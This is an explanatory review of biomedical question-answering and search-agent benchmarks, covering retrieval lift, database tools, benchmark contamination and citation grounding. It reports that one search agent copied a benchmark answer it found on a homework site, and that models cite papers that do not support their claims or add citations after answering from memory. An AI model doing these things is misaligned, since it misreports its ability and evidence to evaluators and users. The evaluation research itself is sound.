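The questions come from HemOnc.org, a wiki in which cancer doctors record drug regimens and the trials behind them. Chen and colleagues linked its trials to their PubMed articles and registry entries, then added FDA approval data and share prices, all as of April 2025. After removing duplicates and ambiguous cases, they had 121 trials. They wrote five questions about each, 605 in total, needing one to five hops. Another 484 simpler questions test agents that operate a web browser by looking at screenshots and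 clicking.

Running the most elaborate agents on all 605 questions was too expensive or impractical, so the team tested them on a subset of 50, with ten for each number of hops. "Deep research" in the table means the agent could search repeatedly before answering.

| System (spring 2025) | One hop (of 10) | Two to five hops (of 40) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, deep research | 10 | 15.5 (39%) | 25.5 |
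| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 10 | 14.5 (36%) | 24.5 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 10 | 10 (25%) | 20 |
| o3, search | 10 | 9 (23%) | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a browser | 10 | 8 (20%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | 9 | 5 (13%) | 14 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro, search | 8 | 2 (5%) | 10 |

The paper's best-known result is that no system got more than 40% of the multi-hop questions right, but this overall score combines questions of very different difficulty. Gemini's deep research agent answered eight of the ten two-hop questions and none of the five-hop ones. o3's agent got five of the ten four-hop questions right but only three of the ten three-hop ones, although the paper describes accuracy as falling with every added hop. Such reversals are expected with only ten questions at each level.

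Claude was much better at finding the PubMed ID of a trial's paper when it had a set place to start. Without one, it succeeded 11.6% of the time and often returned a valid ID for a plausible but wrong paper. When it started from the HemOnc.org home page, it succeeded 43.0% of the time.

Scores on the full set of 605 questions are harder to interpret, because the correct answer to 152 of them is some form of "not applicable". A system that always gave this answer would score 25.1% without looking anything up, which is higher than five of the seven results the team reports for the full set, including GPT-4.1 with search (13.2%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash with search (22.8%). On the four-hop questions it would score 68%, higher than any system tested. GPT-4.1 without tools got half of the four-hop questions right, but none of the 39 whose answer was something other than "not applicable".

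Chen and colleagues therefore also report scores without these questions. On the remaining questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 5.1% without tools and 24.5% with a search, a retrieval lift of 19.4 points. Most of the lift comes from one-hop questions, where its accuracy rises from 8.3% to 76.0%. It answers none of the five-hop questions correctly, with or without a search.

Some later work uses only the small subset, which was chosen to leave out the "not applicable" answers. *MedResearcher-R1* (2025) even describes MedBrowseComp as a set of 50 questions. Its agent, a 32-billion-parameter model with a tool that searches FDA and trial databases directly, scored 27.5 out of 50, against 25.5 for o3's agent, but a two-question lead is too small to show that it is better. The score does exceed the 40% ceiling, because even if the agent got all ten one-hop questions right, it must have earned at least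 17.5 points on the other 40, or 44%.

All these systems date from 2025, and the 40% figure from May of that year, so current agents would probably score much higher. MedBrowseComp is modelled on BrowseComp, a general test of hard web searches on which OpenAI's leading models scored below 10% without search in 2025. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that two newer models with search tools, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached about 70% on BrowseComp when given four attempts at each question.

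### Questions for biological databases

Some facts appear mainly in databases, so searching articles may not find them. GeneTuring tests this kind of knowledge with a set of genomics questions. GeneGPT, an early system for answering such questions, was built by a team led by Qiao Jin, who also led PubMedQA. It prompts a language model with a few worked examples of how to write queries to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

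In *BioHarness*, Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on both GeneTuring and MedQA with several retrieval methods. The scores are out of 100.

| Set-up | MedQA (US) | GeneTuring |
|---|---|---|
| No documents or tools | 82.0 | 7.9 |
| Search of 20 million PubMed abstracts | 84.0 | 8.9 |
| GeneGPT's database tools | 83.2 | 34.5 |
| BioHarness (abstracts, databases and tissue measurements) | 85.9 | 54.6 |

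A model that could pass a medical licensing exam from memory could answer almost none of the GeneTuring questions that way. Searching abstracts barely improved its score, while access to databases multiplied it. The model's MedQA score would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for genetics work.

One of the study's examples shows why more searching doesn't fix this. The question uses AGTIL, an outdated name for the gene now called ASIP. The old name didn't appear in the retrieved abstracts, so the system kept finding unrelated genes with similar-looking names and eventually gave up. A single query to a database of gene names returned the answer.

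Databases can also make an answer worse. For the gene CRP, the articles correctly identified the liver as where it is active. A tissue database added weak signals from other organs, and the system included them in its answer.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*, built a much larger test of whether models can write database queries correctly. It has 7,040 questions, each paired with a query to one of 34 tools from NCBI, UniProt (a protein database) and Ensembl (a genome database). The team worked backwards from the queries:

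1. They generated queries from each tool's documentation, ran them, and discarded any that failed or returned nothing useful.
2. OpenAI's o3 wrote questions that each result would answer.
3. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed questions that the result didn't help to answer.
4. People with training in bioinformatics corrected or deleted the rest.

The team marks a model by running its query and comparing the result with that of the reference query. The main score measures how similar the two results are in meaning, and a query that fails scores zero. A stricter measure counts only identical results.

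Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best commercial model, with a main score of 81.4. Its queries ran successfully 89.4% of the time but gave the identical result only 6.5% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 55.4, mainly because most of its NCBI queries failed. Qwen3-4B, a very small model that the team trained on BioTool's own examples, scored 93.6, with 42.4% of its results identical.

Much of this advantage came from familiarity with the particular tools. When the training data excluded the tools used in the test, the small model scored 84.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex scored 83.5.

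Many of the failures came from using the wrong terms. One question asked which genetic variants tend to occur together in a goat population. Claude entered the species as "goat" and got an error, because Ensembl expects "capra_hircus". The small model entered the correct name and received a list of variants, but it filtered them with a different statistic from the one in the reference query, which can select different pairs. The main score can give too much credit for this kind of mistake, because two lists of variants look similar even when they contain different variants.

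Gao and colleagues also tested whether database tools improve the final answers. Two annotators compared GPT-5.1's answers to 1,408 questions with and without database results. When the results came from the small model's queries, the annotators preferred the answer with database results 75.3% of the time and the one without 6.3% of the time, and judged the rest equally good or equally bad. When the results came from the reference queries, the annotators preferred the answer with database results 90.3% of the time.

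The comparison is less fair than it looks because the prompt for the version without tools told GPT-5.1 to give its best plausible answer and not to say that it didn't know. A model with no access to the data would often do better to abstain. The test therefore shows that retrieved data beats forced guesses, which are easier to beat than honest answers from memory.

### Tests that combine several kinds of source

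A medical question may need a database for one step and an article for the next. *Weaving Multi-Source Evidence for Biomedical Reasoning* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BioMedHop, a benchmark built to control which sources a system can use. Its 10,045 questions come from two knowledge graphs, Monarch and SPOKE. A question might name two diseases and ask which gene they share, or describe a chain from a body part through a gene to a drug and ask for the missing disease. The tester can supply evidence from the graphs, articles, the web or a mixture while keeping the question and correct answer the same, so differences in the score should reflect the source.

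GPT-4 Turbo averaged 18.2% with no retrieval, 30.1% with articles, 29.2% with web pages and 59.8% with BioWeave, the team's own system for combining all three sources. Many of the questions exist both with and without answer options. On questions about what two things have in common, articles raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 23.0% to 57.6% when the options were included. Without the options, it scored 2.4% whether or not it had the articles, so the articles apparently helped it only when it could pick an answer from a list.

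BioWeave has an advantage because the knowledge graphs also define the correct answers. If the graphs don't record that two diseases share a gene, a system that finds the link in a recent article gets no credit. Counting questions have the same problem, since the expected number is based on the diseases in the graphs. BioMedHop measures how a system uses different sources better than it measures whether the answers are medically complete.

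MedHopQA has 1,000 questions on diseases, genes and chemicals, many of them about rare diseases. Answering them requires facts from more than one document, and there are no options to choose from. A model may still answer without searching, because all the documents may have been in its training data. *CaresAI at BioCreative IX Track 1* (2025) describes an entry to the MedHopQA competition that fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical question sets, which adds to the model's stored knowledge instead of helping it to look things up.

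Retrieval also doesn't always improve accuracy on multi-hop questions. *BioHopR* (2025) contains one-hop and two-hop questions drawn from PrimeKG, the graph that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used for MedQA. *SSE-Bio* (Meng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) later found that GPT-4o without tools scored 14.6% on the two-hop questions with a single answer, while two retrieval systems scored 7.5% and 8.9%. The best agent reached 21.4%. These scores are low enough that retrieval had plenty of room to help, so the weaker systems were probably finding the wrong facts or failing to follow the links between them.

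### Comparing agents that have the same tools

Published scores for agents are hard to compare because each team builds its own tools and harness, the program that controls when the model searches, what it keeps in memory and when it stops. In *BioMedArena*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a shared set-up with 75 biomedical tools and tested 12 models on it. They also ran each model without tools, which gives a closed-book score for comparison.

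On LAB-Bench 2, a set of biology research tasks, the seven commercial models scored between 48.1% and 52.1% without tools, and between 59.8% and 82.3% with the same tools and harness. Gemini 3 Flash had the second-highest score without tools and the lowest with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved from the middle of the group to first. At least among these models, a model's score without tools was a poor guide to how well it would use them.

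Tools helped much less on Medbullets, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Opus 4.6 scored 89.9% without tools and 92.2% with them.

The gains reflect repeated attempts and voting as well as retrieval. In the full setup with tools, four copies of the model work on each question, share their findings and vote. Wu and colleagues tested simpler arrangements with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BixBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. The model scored 17.1% without tools, 28.3% with a single round of tool use and 42.4% with the full setup. More than half of the improvement came after the first round of tool use, from further searching, repeated attempts and voting combined. A cleaner test would also give the model without tools four attempts and a vote.

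### What models can answer without searching

A task may not require retrieval even if it appears to. The table lists published scores with and without tools or documents. It omits BioTool because BioTool reports only which answers people preferred, not how many were correct without tools. One of BioTool's sample questions asks for short definitions of the major severe immunodeficiency disorders, which a good model could probably give from memory.

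| Test | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBrowseComp, questions with a real answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| GeneTuring | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.9 | 54.6 |
| BioMedHop | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.2% | 59.8% |
| LAB-Bench 2: databases, tables, supplementary files | Average of six | 10–25% | 50–65% |
| LAB-Bench 2: articles, patents, trials | Average of six | 75–93% | 0.7 to 9.4 points higher |

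The two LAB-Bench 2 rows come from the same models with the same tools. The models answered most questions about research articles, patents and clinical trials without search, although such questions seem to require it. The models may have learned the facts in training, or the wording may make the answers easy to infer, and the averages are not enough to tell which. Questions that depend on a database record or a table in a supplementary file were much harder to answer from memory. The type of source seems to matter more than whether a question mentions research.

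Closed-book scores also rise as models learn more. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the best model, given four attempts and no tools, answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once. When agents did search, more than half of their queries came from the model's own ideas rather than anything it had found, much like MedVRAG's search for retinal damage.

Guessing an answer and then checking it is a sensible way to search, and doctors often do it. It is a problem only if the score is meant to show that the agent can find things it doesn't already suspect. To test that, the team removed every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection. Six models averaged 26.1% without tools but 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents, some of which resembled good evidence. The team takes this as a sign that agents depend on finding confirmation. That is plausible, but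 part of the drop may reflect good judgement, because an agent that finds no support for a guess has some reason to drop it.

The team then wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. No model got more than 2% right without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions probably weren't much harder in themselves. This work wasn't medical, but MedBrowseComp has the same weakness as BrowseComp, since its facts stop at April 2025 and newer models will have had more chances to learn them.

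### When an agent finds the test itself

Searching the live web creates another problem, because the test questions and their answers may be online. An agent that finds them has retrieved the answers rather than medical evidence. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on six medical benchmarks. They mainly used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches they could inspect. A language model judged whether each page the agent read revealed the answer, and about 95% of the leaks it flagged on MedQA were real.

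Tongyi found the answer to 34 of the 1,273 MedQA questions (2.7%). In one case, it opened a page on the homework site Chegg that contained the question and its answer, abandoned its own reasoning and copied the answer. On MedMCQA, which consists of Indian entrance-exam questions, it found the answers to 24%.

How often benchmark answers turn up during web searches depends heavily on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. For an agent like that, an open-web MedQA score is a poor measure of either medical knowledge or the ability to find evidence.

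The leaks probably had little effect on Tongyi's MedQA score. Its accuracy was 89.0% without search and 91.3% with it. If it would have got 89% of the 34 leaked questions right without the leaks, they corrected about four answers, which added 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by at most about four points on any of the six benchmarks. Their estimates assume that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedQA, the agent did worse when its search results included exam or dataset sites (88.0%, against 92.8% otherwise), perhaps because it searched more when a question was difficult.

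The same problem could affect the disputed comparison of general models with clinical search tools. The effect is probably small, since web search gave GPT-5.2 no clear advantage in Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's rerun. Researchers can reduce the risk by saving every page an agent reads and running tests in a closed collection of documents. Blocking the sites that host datasets isn't enough, because exam questions also appear on forums and study sites.

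MedBrowseComp, which Wang and colleagues didn't test, published its test questions in encoded form so that an ordinary search wouldn't reveal them. But the benchmark also released the cleaned table of trials, treatments and papers used to build the questions, and an agent that found the table could skip some of the look-ups. BioTool avoids this problem because its models can query only the three scientific databases.

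### What identifier questions leave out

These tests often use trial numbers, gene names and dates as answers because they are easy to mark. In MedBrowseComp, an inexpensive model grading the answers agreed with two human markers on 98% of the small set. Free-text medical advice is much harder to grade, as doctors' disagreements over clinical search tools showed.

The drawback is that most of these questions are unlike the ones doctors ask. A doctor may well need to know whether a drug has approval or which trials are open to a patient, but doesn't need a company's share price on the day of an approval. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DEEPMED* that MedBrowseComp doesn't target diagnosis or clinical decisions. Each of its questions has one short answer in one authoritative source, whereas no single source settles the general question of whether statins help before heart surgery,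 because the trials disagree.

Skill at finding information may not carry over to interpreting it clinically. In the *DEEPMED* comparison, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 87.9% on MedQA, against 88.1% for a similar model without its search training. The paper's explanation is that general search agents often find the right information but can't interpret it in a clinical context. MedQA is weak evidence for this, because the model without search training already scored so high that retrieval could add little. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, the search agent scored 35.4% and the other model 26.4%.

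Live sources also make it difficult to keep the answers correct. The Orange Book changes as patents expire and companies win new approvals, so a question needs a cut-off date such as December 2024. An agent that reads today's page may then give the current answer and be marked wrong. Marking only the final answer also gives an agent that guesses the right date the same credit as one that found it in the Orange Book. Telling them apart requires checking the evidence too.

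## Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

A test that grades only the answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a careful search. Test designers can also grade the sources a system finds and cites. The goal is a grounded answer, one whose claims rest on sources the system retrieved.

### Three measures for one answer

Three measures cover most of what researchers check:

retrieval recall = relevant documents found / all relevant documents

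citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

claim support = claims that a cited source backs / all claims

Suppose someone asks a system whether taking statins before bypass surgery prevents atrial fibrillation, as in PubMedQA's example item. The collection holds five relevant papers, and the search finds three. The system then writes this hypothetical answer, with four claims and three citations.

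| Claim | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| At one hospital, 16% of statin users and 33% of other patients developed atrial fibrillation | The 2011 hospital study | Yes |
| Pooled randomised trials found a lower risk in bypass patients | The 2017 analysis of 18 trials | Yes |
| A placebo-controlled trial of 1,922 people found almost no difference | A paper on statins and cholesterol levels | No |
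| Patients who take statins should stop before surgery | None | No source |

Retrieval recall is 3/5, or 60%. Citation precision is 2/3, or 67%, and claim support is 2/4, or 50%.

The claim about the large trial is true, but if that trial was one of the two papers the search missed, the model must have recalled the result and cited the wrong paper for it. The advice to stop taking statins has no source and could do harm. PubMedQA's scoring would not penalise either problem, because it would check only whether the answer ended in "yes".

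A system can easily raise its citation precision and claim support by making fewer claims. If the system deleted the last two claims, both scores would rise to 100%, but the reader would not learn of the large trial that found no benefit. Retrieval recall would stay at 60%, so it is worth measuring separately.

### BioASQ: separate marks for searching and answering

BioASQ is a yearly competition in which biomedical experts write questions and list the relevant papers and answers. MIRAGE borrowed its yes-or-no questions, but the full competition has three phases:

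- In Phase A, systems search PubMed for relevant papers and passages. BioASQ's *Task 14B Guidelines* allow at most ten of each and count only titles and abstracts.
- In Phase A+, systems answer the questions without any material from the experts.
- In Phase B, the experts supply relevant papers and passages, and the systems answer again.

Phase B supplies the evidence, as standard PubMedQA does. The gap between Phase B and Phase A+ scores therefore gives a rough idea of how much worse systems do when they have to find the evidence themselves.

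*Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results for 280 new questions, released in four batches. The table averages the best score from each batch. All scores run from 0 to 1, but each question type has its own measure.

| Question type | Questions | Best score without supplied evidence | Best score with supplied evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 65 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
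| One name, such as a gene | 71 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A list of names | 71 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The other 73 questions asked for a summary, which experts mark by hand.

The best systems answered nearly all the yes-or-no questions correctly without supplied evidence, even though the search results were poor. The best retrieval score averaged only 0.24 on a scale that rewards ranking relevant papers near the top. A yes-or-no score is evidently a very poor measure of a system's search. List questions are more informative because a system has to find every item, and a general impression of the topic is not enough.

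The retrieval scores will probably rise once the experts have reviewed the systems' submissions, because until then a relevant paper they hadn't listed counts as a mistake. BioASQ also has no closed-book phase, and a system in Phase A+ can answer from memory, so the results don't show how much its own search helped.

A companion task, Synergy, tests whether there is enough evidence to answer a question. Experts pose questions on developing topics, judge the papers that systems find, and mark a question as ready once the evidence is sufficient. None of the 63 new questions was ready in the first round, but 61 were by the end of the fourth.

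### BioGen: checking every citation

BioASQ scores the papers and the answers, but it doesn't check whether each sentence has a source. BioGen does check this. It is part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. Systems answer health questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, such as which tests can confirm a urinary tract infection. An answer can have up to 250 words, with up to three PubMed citations per sentence.

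*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Experts fully assessed 17 runs, each a complete set of answers to 30 questions.

| What the experts measured | Average of 17 runs | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with an acceptable answer | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| Cited papers relevant to the question | 85% | 50% | 97% |
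| Citations that support their sentence (citation precision) | 63% | 23% | 92% |
| Sentences with a supporting citation (claim support) | 64% | 31% | 88% |
| Share of all relevant papers cited (retrieval recall) | 6% | 2% | 14% |

Almost every answer was acceptable, meaning it at least partially answered the question, but more than a third of the citations didn't support the sentences that cited them. Most of the cited papers were on the right topic, so a reader who only glanced at their titles would probably miss the problem.

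Scoring answers alone would also have ranked some systems wrongly. One run gave acceptable answers to 97% of the questions, but only 29% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. Another gave acceptable answers to 90%, and 74% of its citations did.

The organisers measured retrieval recall against every relevant paper that any team had cited, and a 250-word answer has room for only a few of them, so the low recall isn't evidence of bad searching.

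In a second BioGen task, systems had to find papers that support or contradict a given sentence. They were much worse at finding contradictions. In the expert evaluation, the best precision was 68% for supporting papers, counting partial support, and about 8% for contradicting ones. On a question like the statins one, where the trials disagree, a system with this weakness could give well-cited but one-sided advice.

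Expert marking is expensive, so the organisers also had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge the citations. On the same 17 runs, the model rated 89% of citations as supporting their sentences, while the experts rated 63% as doing so. Every run scored higher with the model than with the experts, and one run got 94% from the model and 52% from the experts. Gupta and colleagues say that the two kinds of evaluation show similar patterns, and plan to study how closely they agree. Even if the rankings are similar, the automatic percentages are too high to take literally. The 23 runs that teams submitted later have only automatic scores.

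### Real papers that don't support the claim

Recent language models with search tools seem to invent references less often than they cite real papers that don't support their claims.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested this with 12,553 research questions that have no settled answer, such as whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system can slow Alzheimer's disease. When a question has a known answer, a model may reproduce the source usually cited for it. An open question has no standard answer to repeat, so the model has to gather evidence and state what is still unknown.

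Models get up to ten rounds with ten tools, which search PubMed, trial registries, and databases of drugs, proteins and genes. A language model writes a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question before any marking starts. For the Alzheimer's question, an answer must mention a particular protein, acknowledge that no such treatment has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid saying that one works. Each criterion has a weight, w, from 1 to 3, and a judge gives it a verdict, v, of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0 (not met). The score is

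score = Σ wv / Σ w

If the three criteria had weights of 2, 3 and 1, an answer that met the first and third but only partly met the second would score (2 + 1.5 + 1) / 6 = 0.75. A score of 0.5 or higher counts as solving the question.

Jeong then audited 4,863 citations from three open models: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Only about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that don't exist. But when Jeong used GLM-5.1 to check the abstracts of 4,649 real citations against the claims they were cited for, it classified 15.9% as not supporting them. In one case, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a study of eye disease that doesn't mention vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model's text named the correct trial.

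The 15.9% figure for unsupportive citations depends on the judge and on what counts as support. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, put it at 10.6%, and a small check by people without medical expertise also flagged fewer citations. The first judge rated only 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting their claims and 46.7% as partly supporting them, so citation precision is 84% if partial support counts and 37% if it doesn't. Jeong treats the 15.9% as provisional until medical experts have checked it. The finding that unsupportive citations are far more common than invented ones is much more reliable, because both judges' ratings showed it.

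*When fluency outpaces provenance* describes SourceCheckup, an evaluation of whether cited sources support the medical statements in models' answers. Some answers with working links were still not fully supported, even when the model used retrieval. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for checking each claim in a RAG answer separately.

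*OpenBioRQ* also separates models that score alike on the older benchmarks. Six open models scored between 89.9% and 93.8% on MedQA and between 78.3% and 80.5% on PubMedQA. On the 657 hardest open questions, they solved between 3.5% and 26.6%. Part of this contrast comes from how the questions were selected, because Jeong chose them from those that three of the six models had failed in an earlier run.

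Search tools added surprisingly little to these scores. GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% of the hard questions with tools and 30.8% without them, while GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% with tools and 60.8% without. Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage, mainly because the margins of error overlap. That conclusion is reasonable for GLM-5.1 but too strong for GPT-5.5. Tools probably helped GPT-5.5 somewhat, because its 5.9-point gain is a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

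### Citations added after the answer

A system can write its answer from memory and then look for papers to cite. The citations may be good, but they had no part in producing the answer.

In two BioGen runs, one team had DeepSeek-R1 write the answers first, according to NIST's *Runs*, a page that describes the entries. A search then found up to 30 papers, and a smaller model kept those that seemed to support the text. In other runs, the same team had DeepSeek-R1 write only from passages that the system had already found.

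| Run | Order | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| expd | Answer, then search | 82% | 86% |
| empd | Answer, then search | 84% | 95% |
| afmmdn | Search, then answer | 93% | 88% |
| afmmd | Search, then answer | 98% | 86% |

Searching before answering gave better citation precision, but claim support was about as high when the system answered first and then searched. These automatic scores are generous, so the true figures are probably lower. Even so, a high claim-support score doesn't prove that a system based its answer on what it found.

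Whether a model searches before or after it answers matters most when its memory is out of date. In the example of probiotics for premature babies, a model that remembers only the 2014 Cochrane review could easily find that review and cite it. The citation would support the claim, but the reader wouldn't learn about the 2023 update. A system that searched first might also miss the update, but it would at least have a chance of finding it before answering.

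### Swapping the passage

Researchers can test whether a model uses its evidence by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. In the fullest version of this test, the model gets the same question four times.

| Passage in the prompt | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| None | What the model already knows |
| The right passage | Whether it can use good evidence |
| An irrelevant passage | Whether it can ignore material that doesn't help |
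| A false passage | Whether it notices a conflict with what it knows |

MedQA as developers usually run it has only the version with no passage, and standard PubMedQA has only the version with the right one.

For MedQA's chlamydia question, the right passage is the textbook paragraph on white cells in the urine. An irrelevant passage might discuss hip fractures, and a false one might state that chlamydia never causes white cells to appear in the urine. A model that answers "chlamydia" with each of these passages, and with no passage, has sensibly rejected the false one but may also have ignored the right one. To test whether the model uses the right passage, researchers need some questions that it gets wrong without a passage.

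*ClashEval* (2024) separated cases where only the model's own answer was right from cases where only the passage was right.

| Model | Followed the passage when only its own answer was right | Followed the passage when only the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

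Claude Opus and GPT-4o were equally good at accepting a correction, but GPT-4o was about twice as likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. A test that supplied only correct passages would not have shown this difference. All these models are now old, so the study's design is more useful than its percentages.

In November 2024, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues applied similar tests to medicine in *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, using questions from MedQA, PubMedQA\*, BioASQ and the medical part of MMLU. In one test, they varied the share of useful documents from 0% to 100%, filled the rest with irrelevant ones, and let the model reply "insufficient information". In another, they made minimal edits to documents to make them persuasive but false.

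With only irrelevant documents, the models mostly replied that they had insufficient information, even though the prompt told them to answer from their own knowledge if they were certain. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, had answered 79.2% of the MedQA questions correctly without documents, so it was probably declining many questions it could have answered. Replacing a fifth of the irrelevant documents with useful ones raised accuracy sharply. But even when every document was useful, accuracy was far lower than in the ordinary test, which gave no option to decline. Ngo and colleagues suggest that in ordinary tests models often answer when they aren't confident. Overall, they found that the models had limited ability to handle irrelevant or false material.

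More recent work still finds a gap between having evidence and using it. In a 2026 experiment by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, for example, unrelated documents pushed every model below its closed-book score. *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,505 biomedical questions through a system that searches a store of earlier records. The system retrieved a record with the right answer for 584 questions and answered 614 correctly, an accuracy of 41%. It got some questions wrong even though it had retrieved the right answer, and got at least 30 right with no matching record. The accuracy score alone does not reveal either pattern.

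Some researchers now include these variations in their standard tests. In *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026) evaluate their models on PubMedQA with the abstract, with the question alone, and with distractor abstracts added. Running all three versions takes little extra work, and reporting all three scores shows readers much more clearly how a model uses evidence than the usual PubMedQA score does.

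### Making the model search

A model with a search tool may not use it. On one set of hard questions in *OpenBioRQ*, GLM-5.1 answered 65% without any tool calls and DeepSeek-V4 answered 62%. When testers compare results with and without search, some of the "with search" answers therefore also come from memory. Testers can avoid this by requiring the model to search at least once before it answers.

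Dorm and Vesterbacka (October 2026) used forced searches in their evaluation, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*. Both work for Redpine, which sells AI systems access to scientific articles, so the company was testing its own product. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 SciFact, a public set of 208 biomedical claims, and asked whether the literature supports or refutes each one. In every version with a tool, the model had to call that version's main tool first and could choose after that.

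| Version | Correct verdicts (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 87.6% |
| Web search | 93.1% |
| Redpine | 94.4% |
| Redpine, then web search if needed | 93.9% |

Search added 5.5 to 6.8 points, a credible gain because the version without tools used the same model, questions and instructions. Redpine's lead over web search is only 1.3 points, or fewer than three claims per run, which is too small to show that its product is better. Dorm and Vesterbacka acknowledge that a test on which the model already scores nearly 88% from memory can't measure the benefit of retrieval well.

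They also wrote 179 new questions, each based on one paper. Claude Opus 5 stated 80.1% of the required facts with Redpine and web search together, and 70.2% with web search alone. This test had no forced calls and no version without tools, so it compares two search set-ups and cannot measure retrieval lift. It also favoured Redpine, because every question came from a paper in its collection. Adding Redpine raised the score by 14.6 points when the paper was behind a paywall and by 6.7 points when it was free to read. Access to closed journals is part of what the company sells, so the larger gain reflects a real benefit, but mainly for questions that depend on such papers.

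The marking is less certain than these figures suggest. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers, and three experts checked a sample. The experts' agreement on whether an answer stated a fact was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, well below the minimum of 0.80 that the company had set in advance. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore declined to call the judge adequate, which is to their credit. Correcting the judge's marks with the experts' marks gave an estimated gain of 15.5 points, with a range from −1.9 to +33.0. Human marking can't easily fix an unreliable automatic judge if the experts disagree this much.

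Forcing a model to search guarantees that it receives some results, but it may not use them properly or change its answer. Forced search can also overstate the benefit to real users, whose models may not search. A more complete test would compare no tools, optional search and forced search, and would also change some of the retrieved passages. None of Redpine's tests checked whether the citations in the answers supported the claims.

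### When a correct answer from memory is enough

One objection to scoring the evidence is that users mostly want the right answer. When a good model can already answer correctly without a search, searching adds little and takes time and money. Even a citation added afterwards can give the reader something useful to check.

This is a good reason not to fail a correct answer merely because the model recalled it, but a weaker reason to ignore the evidence. Users usually can't tell which of the model's answers are correct. A supporting citation lets them check, but a citation to the wrong paper wastes their time or, worse, makes an unchecked claim look reliable.

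Testers can accommodate both points by reporting answer accuracy and evidence quality as separate scores. They can also mark the evidence more strictly where errors are costly or the facts change, as with drug doses and current guidelines. For those questions, a source must do more than exist and support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that it must suit the user's situation, which depends on the source's study design, date and patients. The 2011 statins study would pass a citation check for its own result, but a surgeon deciding how to treat patients today would also need the later trials.
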